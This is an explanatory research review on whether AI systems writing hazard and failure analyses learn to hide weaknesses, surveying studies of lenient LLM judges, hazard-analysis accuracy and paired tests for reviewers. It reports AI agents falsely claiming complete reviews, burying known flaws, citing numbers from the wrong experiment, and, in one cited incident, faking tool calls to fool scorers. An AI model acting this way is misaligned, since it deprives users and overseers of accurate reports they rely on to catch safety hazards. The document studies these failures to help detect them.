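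How much an assertive tone sways a judge depends heavily on the judging procedure. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that making one of two candidate answers more assertive shifted the probability of the outcome by 8 to 14 percentage points under the most vulnerable procedure, and by at most 2 under the most resistant one. The study attributes the larger shifts to scoring criteria such as fluency and authority, which give credit for sounding sure.

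Some tricks are also less effective against better judges. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model trained against a small judge with 3 billion parameters learned to write overlong replies and reaffirm details needlessly. These tricks all worked less well on Claude-4.5-Opus, which was not used in training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, by contrast, the trained model also fooled a judge that was not used in training. This may be because a strong judge can spot padding more easily than a plausible wrong answer.

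Eloquence alone may not have much effect either. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tried to separate the content of legal arguments from their rhetoric, with one model arguing a case before another. The differences were small, and only one pairing of advocate and judge, in one of the two comparisons, showed a statistically significant difference.

### Lenient and harsh reviewers

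An automated reviewer can identify a weakness and still be lenient in scoring it. In one example from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude 4.6 Opus noted that a Thai bar exam answer didn't cite the provision that decided the case, but called the reasoning acceptable and awarded 5.5. Three human examiners gave the same answer scores of 1, 7 and 8, so people can be just as lenient.

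Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, found a more general leniency when models graded 224 exam answers by high school students. They examined the 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro and the human grader differed by at least two points. In 26 of these, the two disagreed about how serious an error was, and the model often gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20, the model was too lenient about logical gaps, such as a missing condition. When the model was instructed to verify the work first, the share of all answers with such large disagreements rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. The judges did better on solutions written by models, with Gemini differing this much from the human grader on only 12.8% of them, so they might also grade a design system's analysis more accurately than a student's exam.

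A lenient reviewer may pass a pack with a reported leak, but it may also pass an analysis with an obvious gap. A reviewer's average leniency therefore doesn't show whether hiding a weakness makes a pass more likely.

Automated reviewers vary widely in the average scores they give. Li, Xiong and colleagues compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers. On ten-point scales, Llama-3.3-70B rated papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than people did, depending on the conference. GPT-5.4 rated them about half a point lower than people did at two of the three conferences, and GPT-5.4-mini's average rating was below the human average at all three.

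New versions of one product can differ as much as rival products. In Guo's largest comparison, on 183 randomly drawn submissions, the share of papers on the accept side fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus. The two versions still ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 in a smaller sample, so the newer one mainly applied a stricter standard. That doesn't prove it reacts more harshly to candor, but it changes which packs are borderline, so a leak row that had no effect on the verdict under one version could decide it under the next.

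### What a reviewer needs to catch an omission

A design-generating AI gains less from leaving a hazard out of its failure analysis if the reviewer can detect the omission. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a study from the company Hosho, examined what a judge needs to see to find errors. In one example, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system looks up three passages and answers that they don't settle the question. A judge that read only this answer found nothing wrong in three separate attempts. When the judge also read the passages, it flagged the answer because one of them gave a price range per square foot.

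A failure analysis without the leak row is much like that answer, because the gap appears only when someone compares it with the drawing.

Kumar and colleagues gave three judges claims from a benchmark, either alone or with their source texts. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the sources and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, but showing any of them the source was the cheapest way to improve the result.

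For the leak, the source would have to include the fitting's position above the electronics, the seal's grade, data on how it ages, and the service life in the brief. If the aging data don't exist, a better model can only use its general knowledge of seals.

Three of the study's other findings need care in this setting:

- **A model answer can mislead the judge.** On news summaries, a correct reference summary placed beside the article removed 82% of the precision that the article had added. There are many acceptable ways to summarize an article, and there are many acceptable failure analyses of a battery. A good analysis of an older pack may therefore be a poor yardstick for a new one.
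- **A small part of the source was usually enough.** The most relevant 11% preserved 98% of the judge's ability to find errors. But relevance here meant closeness to the claims under examination. An analysis that never mentions seals makes no claim about them, so the same filter could discard the page on how seals age.
- **Comments from an uninformed judge can do harm.** On a test of following instructions, a system met 84% of its constraints at first and 70% after revising in response to a judge that had not seen the task. When the prompt only told it to revise, without any comments, it reached 87%.

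Kumar and colleagues wrote down numerical predictions before their experiments and report that most of these predictions failed, so the measured effects are more useful than the theory behind them. The experiments also dealt mainly with faults in what a text says, and a row missing from a failure analysis may be harder to spot.

### A paired test with one leak

A team can measure how its own reviewer reacts to a disclosed weakness by giving it two failure analyses of the same battery pack, one that reports the pack's leak and one that leaves it out. Two further versions of the analysis help explain the result.

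| Version | Fitting | Leak row |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Above the electronics | States the leak, with honest ratings |
| Omitted | Above the electronics | A harmless row of the same length takes its place |
| Reassuring | Above the electronics | Mentions the leak but says the seal provides robust protection |
| Repaired | Moved to a safe place | A harmless row, as in the omitted version |

The reviewer rewards omission if it scores the omitted version higher than the candid one, and rewards tone if it scores the reassuring version higher than the candid one. Comparing the omitted and repaired versions shows whether the reviewer can find the leak unaided. If it scores them alike, even though the pack in the omitted version can catch fire, it is relying on the design system to report the hazard. A low score for the candid version is not in itself a fault, because the pack is dangerous.

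The team would need to test many designs, not just one pack, because reviewers' scores vary between attempts. Each design should have one hazard that an expert or a test has confirmed, and the set should include minor hazards as well as fires. Every review should start in a fresh session, with the model version and instructions that the team uses in training. Reviewing each version at least twice would show how much scores vary when nothing has changed.

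For each design, the team subtracts the candid score from the omitted score. If the average difference over n designs is d̄ and the differences have a standard deviation s, the 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar d \;\pm\; t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where t is close to 2. Suppose that the omitted version scores 0.40 points higher on average and s is 1. With 150 designs, as many as Leysen and colleagues had papers, the interval runs from 0.24 to 0.56, which is clear evidence of a reward for silence. With 21 designs, the number of papers in Guo's deletion experiment, it runs from −0.06 to 0.86 and the team could not rule out that the row made no difference. Very small effects need far more reviews. Howell and colleagues collected 80,500 responses to each of their five prompts, and could detect that a less prestigious university lowered an editor's quality score by about 1%.

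If the reward is acceptance, the team should also count changed verdicts. Suppose that 18 of the 150 packs pass only when the analysis omits the leak, 4 pass only when it reports the leak, and the other 128 get the same verdict either way. If reporting the leak had no effect, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 times in 1,000. In this example, disclosure lowers the acceptance rate by 14 packs in 150, or about 9 percentage points. A developer needs this figure to compare the rewards for hiding and reporting.

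The team should repeat the test whenever the reviewer's model changes, and run it both with and without the data on how seals age. If the version that omits the weakness scores higher without the data and lower with them, the team can remove the incentive to omit the weakness by giving the reviewer the data.

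## How working AI agents report on their own work

A reviewer who can't find the leak without help depends on the design system's report, including its account of how thoroughly it checked. Suppose the failure analysis of the battery pack begins with "all 60 fittings checked" and has no row for a leak. The reviewer will probably assume the fittings are sound. But if the system opened the drawings of only 20 fittings, the missing row is no evidence that the other 40 are sound.

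No published study appears to have checked such statements for design systems, but researchers have checked them for AI agents, which are models that work through a task in steps by opening files, running commands and using other tools. The software around an agent records each step, so researchers can compare the agent's account with what it did.

### Claims to have read everything

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues gave agents five review jobs in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026): audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review an infrastructure configuration (100 files), decide whether a payments service was ready for release (221 files), vet a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files), and plan a software team's coming weeks of work from its backlog (519 documents). For each job, the agent wrote a one-page brief and was asked to report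 how it had scoped its review.

Nothing prevented the agents from finishing. The tools worked, and even the largest job fit within every proprietary model's context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), filling 76% of the smallest one. The team had planted one to four defects in each set of files, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off.

Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three jobs, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as read if the agent received even one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%). A language-model judge then compared the agent's final report with the list of unread files. The table gives the results as percentages of each model's incomplete runs, rounded to whole numbers.

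| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Left it unmentioned | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 17 | 19 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 41 | 0 | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 25 | 2 | 74 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 24 | 66 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 4 | 40 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 | 10 | 56 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 5 | 37 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 15 | 30 | 55 |
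| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 35 | 13 | 52 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 33 | 8 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 15 | 22 | 63 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 18 | 9 | 74 |
| All | 774 | 20 | 28 | 53 |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two columns misleading, and together those columns cover 80.4% of the incomplete runs. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5, given the same job, honestly reported that it had read 74 proofs line by line and named a group of 113 unread proofs as the main gap in its review.

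A report can also mislead without containing a false statement. GPT-5.6 Terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. A design system could similarly report that it had "processed all 60 fittings" when it had only counted them.

The models differed more in how they misled than in whether they did. Checking reports for false statements would have caught all of Opus 5's misleading reports but few of Grok's, which mostly misled by omission. The split between false claims and omissions is less certain than the total number of misleading reports. When the judge assessed every incomplete run eight times, it gave the same verdict each time for 91% of them, and most of the disagreements were over whether a report had claimed completeness or only failed to mention the gap. Each proprietary model also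 ran in its own vendor's software, so some of the differences between models may come from its built-in instructions.

The 67.9% is not an estimate for everyday work. It comes from only five jobs, which the team made large because smaller ones didn't reliably produce the behavior. The team also refined the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

### What goes missing with the unread files

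Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as runs that opened every file. Each check in the table is one planted defect in one run.

| Kind of run | Checks | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 1,055 | 32.4% |
| Left the gap unmentioned | 650 | 42.0% |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 1,237 | 58.2% |
| Admitted the gap | 478 | 76.8% |

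Agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, partly because these admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were hardest to spot. Across all incomplete runs, agents missed 57.5% of defects, almost the same share as in the runs with false claims. The factor of 1.8 therefore reflects the effect of not reading files, and is not evidence that agents who lie about coverage are worse reviewers than other agents who skip files. The false claim does its harm later, because a reader who doesn't know that 113 proofs are unread has no reason to have someone read them.

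Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had received all the relevant lines, and 1.8% otherwise. Even with all the relevant lines, they failed to report about one defect in six. To see why, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to sign off. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct, familiar form and then found nothing wrong. It also reported that every step came with a justification, although the faulty step was the only one that lacked one.

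Smyth and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation, that the model recognized the argument instead of checking it. If they are right, a design system could describe a hose fitting as being in its usual safe place when its own drawing shows it above the electronics. The failure analysis would then have no row for a leak, even though the system had opened the drawing, was not intentionally hiding anything and could explain what a leak there would do.

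### Splitting the work among subagents

An obvious remedy for unread files is to divide them among subagents, which many agents can start. Subagents are further copies of a model that each handle part of the job and report back. Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models on the same five jobs another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and prohibiting them in the other half.

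| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of the incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

The last row shows the misleading share of incomplete reviews, which were much less common with subagents. The number of misleading reports fell by a third, from 276 to 183, but the share rose because honest admissions fell proportionally more, from 66 to 12. Delegation therefore led to better reviews and fewer misleading reports, but when a review left something out, the report was even less likely to say so. Most of the rise in the misleading share came from the Claude models, since the GPT models were already misleading in about 95% of their incomplete reviews without subagents.

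One possible reason is that the agent writing the report lacks an accurate record of what happened. If a subagent skips ten fittings and doesn't mention this in its summary, the main agent may write "all fittings checked" in good faith. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 (a developer's published account of a model's tests and risks), as quoted by Smyth and colleagues, acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

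### Coding agents and their users

Test jobs don't show how often agents misreport in ordinary use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations between software developers and coding agents. They used one sample to find out how common false or unsupported claims are and a separate one to sort such claims into kinds.

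For the first, they drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. After they removed reports outside the study's scope, 435 remained. One researcher compared each report with the record of the work that preceded it, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradicted or did not support, in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

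The rate is per report, so a long report has more chances to fail than a short one. Claims that could not be confirmed or refuted from the records did not count as unfaithful, which would tend to make the figure too low. The developers all worked on public projects and had agreed to have their sessions logged, so the rate may be different for company projects.

For the second sample, Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 passages that an earlier study by Tang and colleagues had marked as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept a case only if the user challenged the claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They could classify 339 of the claims, and 235 of these (69.3%) overstated the success of the work.

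The selection probably inflates that share. A user soon notices a failed repair when the same error message returns, but may never learn that the agent's explanation of the error was wrong. Users also have little reason to complain about a report that understates finished work. The 69.3% therefore describes mistakes that users caught and agents conceded. Multiplying it by 37.24% would not give the share of all reports that overstate success, and it can't show how often agents err in their own favor, because the method would rarely detect errors in the other direction.

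The individual cases are more informative than the percentage, because many of the false claims came with real evidence. One agent tested a plugin by starting it with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check, but the check had examined the previous version.

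Both mistakes have close equivalents in a failure analysis. A pressure test on a fitting by itself doesn't show that the fitting will hold in a hot, vibrating pack, and a test of last year's seal doesn't cover this year's. In either case, a reviewer who asks for evidence would receive a real test certificate. In 71 of the classified claims, the agent had promised that the software would work under a condition its code did not handle. This resembles an analysis that rates a hazard for normal driving and presents the rating as covering the parked car too.

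Yang and colleagues also found that, after a challenge, users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out the problem. In these cases, 40% of users' messages expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in a random sample from other sessions. If developers train on users' reactions, a false claim that a user discovers could therefore reduce the agent's reward, much like the penalty in the audit condition. But even a reviewer with the full record can miss many false claims. When the team gave GPT-6 Astra the report and the record and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it flagged 60% of them. A detector that the team built around its own classification flagged 87%.

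### Flaws that research agents record and then ignore

Research agents' situation is closer to that of a design system, because a research paper is supposed to state its own limitations. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight combinations of model and software on 100 research tasks drawn from published papers. Each agent had to plan a study, carry it out, write it up and review its own report. Another AI agent then read the complete records of all 800 runs and looked for 45 kinds of failure.

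| Failure | Share of the 800 runs |
|---|---|
| Found a severe flaw in its own work and delivered the work unrepaired | 82.5% |
| Exaggerated the findings while concealing negative results | 78.1% |
| Omitted limitations serious enough to invalidate the findings | 62.2% |
| Missed a fatal flaw in the final review | 62.8% |

Some of the study's other percentages are shares of failures rather than of runs. The judge found 12,712 failures in all, about 16 per run, and 33.5% of those failures fall into the broad category that includes exaggeration and omitted limitations.

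All of these rates depend on the AI judge. The judge agreed fairly well overall with human experts on 50 runs that both had labeled (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but Fei and colleagues don't report agreement for individual kinds of failure. An automatic check also sent analyses back if they lacked depth or covered too few stages of the research, which may have encouraged the judge to find more failures. The definition of an omitted limitation includes both deliberate and careless omissions, so the 62.2% is not evidence of intent.

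The top row is surprising if one expects agents to keep quiet about their weaknesses. In one run, an agent reported that a simple model predicted heating and cooling loads with 22.4% less error than a neural network. The neural network had barely learned anything, so beating it meant little. The agent noticed this and called the main finding "uninterpretable" in its review section, but it still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

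This is closer to burying a flaw than omitting it. A design system might do the same by leaving the leak in row 143 and writing in the summary that the pack meets all safety requirements. The agents often did disclose serious flaws when explicitly asked to review their own work, which is somewhat reassuring for a developer. But they did not have to change the paper afterwards, so they may have had little to lose by being candid.

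### Numbers from the wrong experiment

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined what is wrong with the unsupported numbers in 135 papers that nine AI agents had written for a public benchmark. An automated judge had passed only 21 of the papers on research integrity. The failures were mostly mismatches between the paper and the work the agent had done. Checks of whether the described method matched the code failed 52% of the time, while checks for planted answers in the code failed 1% of the time. Typical papers claimed ten repetitions when the agent had run nine, or 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320.

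The team then examined 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Excluding settings and extraction errors left 211 reported results, 53 of which had no proper support. Forty-seven of those 53 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. After adjusting for how they had picked the numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are of this kind, and conclude that real numbers in the wrong place are a bigger problem than numbers with no source.

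The true share of misplaced results may be well below 81%, because the checking program can match numbers by chance. When the researchers altered the last digits of reported numbers so that the new values were certainly wrong, 88% of these values still matched something in the files. The files contain so many numbers that an invented one would usually appear in them too. Some of the paper's examples do look like real misattribution, such as a standard deviation reported as an average error. But in another, a multiplier of 1.57 matched only a timer reading of 1.57 seconds, which could easily be a coincidence.

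Either way, a reviewer who finds a quoted leak rate somewhere in the test files has only weak evidence that it came from a test of this fitting.

The agents also differed widely. GPT-6 Astra's papers never failed the check of method against code, while Claude Opus 5.5's failed 28% of the time and those of six other agents failed between 56% and 84% of the time. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which is a reason to be suspicious of the results. However, when Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it ranked the three groups of developers in the same order, though it passed 12 papers and GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Inaccurate reporting is common among current agents, but these figures suggest that some of the newest ones do it much less.

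### Whether training explains the reports

Smyth and colleagues designed their benchmark to quantify an observation by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. In April 2026 he described frontier agents that oversell incomplete work and play down its problems, as if they were aiming for apparent success. His description is a practitioner's account and doesn't establish why agents behave that way.

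Developers have noticed the same behavior. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 include scores for false completion claims, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors found in coding work. Like the outside studies, measurements of how often a model makes false claims can't identify the cause.

OpenAI attributed false claims that o3, an older model, made about its actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. This diagnosis is the best support for blaming training. Together with the o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues studied, it makes it plausible that rewards contribute to current agents' false reports. But the diagnosis is a developer's explanation of one model, and none of the four studies in this section changed how an agent was trained.

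OpenAI also tried to fix this by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This doesn't prove that the training failed, because nobody has tested the same models without it, and learning to admit that a task is impossible may not teach a model to admit that it skipped part of a tedious but possible task.

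If training rewards good impressions, agents should err mostly in their own favor. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. Yang and colleagues' second sample would miss modest errors, and Smyth and colleagues did not examine whether agents that had opened every file ever claimed to have opened fewer. Fei and colleagues offer a better comparison. Their judge found 502 runs in which an agent missed a fatal flaw in its own work, and only three in which an agent invented a flaw or wrongly called sound work faulty. But this imbalance may have another cause. People also tend to be generous to their own papers, and a model that learned to write from those papers might be too.

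Several other explanations could account for at least part of the pattern.

An agent may stop early because reading 519 documents takes a lot of work. That would explain the unread files but not a false statement about them, since a true one takes no more effort to write. Effort could still matter if the agent had to search its own record to find out what it had skipped.

The agent may have lost context, either by forgetting what it did or by never receiving the information from a subagent. It is hard to believe that an agent forgot it had opened only one of 240 proofs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that longer runs had worse integrity scores, as one would expect if agents lose track, but the link disappeared when they compared runs by the same agent and controlled for the task.

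Models learn to write from text by people, who rarely list the files they didn't open when they write a report. A model that skipped some files might still write "full review of all 100 files" because such reports usually read that way.

Smyth and colleagues also suggest that training could cause false reports without ever having rewarded one. If the training tasks were so easy that agents always finished them, then "report that the work is done" and "do the work and report it" earned the same reward. The two rules would lead to different behavior only later, on longer jobs. Friedl and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which correct feedback can't distinguish honesty from a rule that happens to give the same answers.

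Each explanation predicts a different response to some change in the set-up:

| Change | Result to expect |
|---|---|
| Show the agent a list of the files it opened just before it writes its report | If lost context is the cause, false claims nearly disappear |
| Stop the agent halfway through and ask for a report | If saving effort on the job is the cause, it admits the gap, since it had no chance to finish |
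| Give the same job to the version from before reinforcement learning | If imitation is the cause, false claims are about as common as in the final version |
| Search the training records for false reports of completion | If missing cases are the cause, there are hardly any; if rewards are the cause, there are many, and they scored well |
| Train two copies, one with a grader that reads only the final report and one with a grader that also sees the record of steps | If rewards are the cause, false claims become more common in the first copy than in the second |

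The first two changes need no training and would be easy to try on the five existing jobs. The last would be the most convincing, because the copies would differ only in what the grader could see, but the grader would have to trust the record, which is no longer a safe assumption. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, into the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Some of the agents expected the scorer to inspect their records and tried out ways to tamper with those records, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

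## Studies of hazard analyses written by AI

Even a complete and accurate record of a design system's work would not show why a hazard is missing from its failure analysis. The system may have failed to identify it. Studies in which general-purpose language models analyzed other people's designs give a rough idea of how often models miss hazards when there is no pressure to get a design accepted.

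### How accurate the analyses are

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model the same diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments and asked each for a HAZOP. On a measure of similarity to a worksheet that experts had prepared, all four scored above 86%. Yet only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. An analysis can evidently read much like an expert's and still consist mostly of scenarios that don't hold up, so a developer who used similarity as the reward could be paying mainly for bad rows. (Siddique, who quotes the range, credits the study to other authors.)

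The Gemini model wrote the most scenarios, 34.3 per worksheet, but at most about 13 of those can have been valid. The models also relied heavily on procedural safeguards. For the battery pack, such a safeguard would be an instruction to inspect the hose fitting every year, whereas an engineer might move the fitting away from the electronics.

For STPA, the results seem to depend on how much information the model is given. In their 2024 study, Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas showed GPT-4 only one command at a time, and about half of the unsafe commands it identified needed correction. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the whole control diagram of an aircraft's brakes, with lists of losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe commands and 50 accident scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA judged 39 of the commands (78%) correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 incorrect.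 They rated 49 of the scenarios (98%) correct and useful.

The 98% looks too generous. The prompt's list of hazards included examples from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those examples. One described a satellite that can't collect data because of a communication error. The annotators passed all 22, which Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend because STPA allows scenarios that no particular command causes. But a satellite scenario doesn't help someone design brakes. The brakes are also a textbook example, which GPT-4o may have seen in training.

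Chatbots working alone did worse in other studies:

- Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, tried ChatGPT on emergency braking and on managing electricity demand. They concluded that it may be inadequate without human intervention, though with careful design it might outperform human experts.
- Thomas (2024), in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, gave ChatGPT the STPA handbook and had it analyze a generic satellite. He found its hazards still very wrong, while it confidently claimed to be following the handbook.
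- Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini failed to think about the system as a whole or to build on their own earlier answers.

Most of these results concern whether the listed items are right, but understatement is about what is missing. A list of 39 correct entries can still omit an important one, and measuring omissions requires a trustworthy list of everything that should be there. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, can produce about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes, but they rely on experts' opinions of the rows because few industrial HAZOPs are available for comparison. Expert lists have gaps too. When Raeisdanaei and colleagues checked a model's "false" links between hazards and losses, they found that some were correct, including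 a link between needless exposure to radiation and physical injury that the handbook had missed.

In *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026), a language model wrote reports on faults in aircraft engines. It covered 34% of the relevant chains of cause and effect from an FMEA when working from its own knowledge, and 71% when the researchers supplied FMEA knowledge. This is only indirect evidence about hazard analysis, because diagnosing a fault is different from foreseeing one. But if unaided coverage of hazards is close to a third, a missing leak row is very weak evidence that training caused the omission.

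A low rating, such as a 6 instead of a 10 for a leak, can also come from lack of skill. Siddique cites a 2025 study by Collier and colleagues in which models were adequate at thinking up hazards but struggled to assess risk with numbers.

The newest model version named in these accuracy studies is GPT-4o, from 2024, so current models may do considerably better. The figures are a baseline for models under no pressure to get a design accepted, though general training on human preferences still puts some pressure on chatbots like these to please.

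### How reading the AI's list first affects the search

Siddique argues that reviewers who read the AI's analysis first are less likely to find the hazards it missed, an effect he calls the competence shadow.

He describes four mechanisms. The AI's list shapes the engineer's idea of what a failure looks like (scope framing), so a list full of pump and hose faults makes it harder to think of a mechanic disabling the alarms during a service. Engineers spend most of their effort checking the written rows because that task has a clear end, unlike searching for missing ones (attention allocation). An engineer who does think of an unlisted hazard may doubt it because the AI didn't list it (confidence asymmetry). Managers who see a draft appear in minutes shorten the schedule (time compression).

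Suppose that the AI finds a share q_AI of the hazards and an engineer working alone would find a share q_h. With one engineer reviewing the AI's analysis, the share they find together is

$$Q = q_{AI} + (1-q_{AI})\,\alpha\,\beta\,\eta\,\gamma\,q_h$$

α, β, η and γ are the fractions of the engineer's ability that remain after scope framing, attention allocation, confidence asymmetry and time compression. Siddique sets them to 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6. If the engineer alone would find 85% of the hazards (q_h = 0.85) and the AI finds 65% (q_AI = 0.65), the engineer then finds only 8.6% of the hazards that the AI missed, and the two together find 68%.

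The formula follows from the model's assumptions, but Siddique acknowledges that none of the values comes from measurements of safety work. His evidence for the mechanisms comes mostly from research on automation and human judgment in general. He also cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's ability.

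Some of the assumptions are also doubtful. Setting β to 0.3 assumes that an engineer who puts in 30% of the search effort finds 30% as many hazards, but the obvious hazards probably turn up early, so the real loss could be smaller. The formula also optimistically assumes that the engineer keeps every real hazard the AI found.

With the same values, the AI would have to find about 84% of hazards by itself before reading its analysis first did no harm. (The paper prints 74%, which doesn't match its own formula.)

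The 8.6% figure matters most for understatement. In the battery example with no penalty for hiding, the system gained by leaving out the leak as long as the reviewer had less than an 18.75% chance of discovering it. An engineer who finds 85% of hazards alone would remove that gain, but not after reading the system's analysis. All of these numbers are invented or assumed, but if reading the analysis makes reviewers any less likely to find omitted hazards, it raises the reward for omitting them.

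Siddique compares four ways of dividing the work. The table's published column gives his figures for the share of hazards found. The last two columns apply his formulas to a single engineer, first with full time and then with 40% less time.

| Arrangement | Published | Full time | 40% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dependency: the AI writes the analysis and people review it | 68% | 70% | 68% |
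| Independent analysis: people and AI work separately, then a lead analyst combines the results | 88% | 84% | 76% |
| Tool augmentation: people do the analysis and the AI handles formatting and cross-references | 84% | 84% | 50% |
| Human-initiated exploration: a person finishes an analysis, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% | 90% | 67% |

The recalculation is needed because the published 68% is for one reviewer with 40% less time, while the 88% is for three people with no time cut. The formula for human-initiated exploration also leaves out time pressure, although Siddique writes that it affects the person's initial analysis.

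Letting the AI go first is clearly the worst arrangement when everyone has their full time. If everyone loses 40% of their time, it does about as well as human-initiated exploration, because cutting human hours doesn't reduce the AI's 65%. Having people work first is therefore an advantage only if they get the time to do so. Independent analysis does better than serial dependency in both cases.

In this model the AI misses hazards only through lack of skill, but the same formulas also give the effect of understatement learned in training. If training lowered the share of hazards the AI reports from 65% to 55%, the total share found would fall by about 9 percentage points under serial dependency with full time and by about 1 point under independent analysis.

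### A slot for every command

If a hazard analysis omits a row, a reviewer has no entry to challenge. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool called Constitutional Meta-STPA that prevents such omissions in part of an STPA. A language model first lists the system's losses, hazards, controllers and commands. An ordinary program then creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and the four ways a command can be unsafe. The model must fill each slot with either an unsafe command or a reason the slot does not apply.

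For the battery pack, "request cooling" would get four slots. The one for "not given when needed" would have to mention the fire in the parked car or give a reason for leaving it out, such as "not applicable, since the cells cannot heat up while the car is parked". An engineer could check that reason and find it false. The slot therefore replaces a silent omission with a claim that someone can test. If reviewers rarely test such claims, training on acceptance would favor whichever reasons they find convincing, true or not.

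The slots also cover only the commands that the model listed. Given the same descriptions of three systems (a car's emergency braking, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing), GPT-4o produced an average of 45 entries per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. With four slots per command, that is roughly 11 commands per system for GPT-4o and 46 for Claude Sonnet 4. If a design system never lists "request cooling", it gets no slots for that command. An FMEA version could avoid this by having a program take the parts list from the drawing, so that all 60 fittings get a slot for leaks.

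Models may also fill slots just because they exist. When Claude Opus 4.8 analyzed the tool itself, it filled all 156 slots and marked none "not applicable". That would mean each of about 39 commands is dangerous in all four ways, which seems unlikely. An acceptance reward could have the opposite effect and lead models to mark more slots "not applicable".

Eight of DeepSeek-V3's replies broke off early, and the tool also recorded those slots as "not applicable". The tool logs such cases separately, but a reader who saw only the label could mistake a technical fault for a judgment that the command was safe.

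Tetteh and colleagues tested the tool's written instructions separately. These contain 21 principles for writing an analysis, such as not inventing safety standards, stating confidence, and considering all four ways a command can be unsafe. The team wrote 20 requests meant to provoke bad behavior, ran each three times under five sets of instructions, and scored every reply from 0 (unsafe) to 2 (fully safe). The average score rose from 1.03 with no principles to 1.85 with all 21, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004). A general list of principles that Anthropic published for Claude raised the average only to 1.05.

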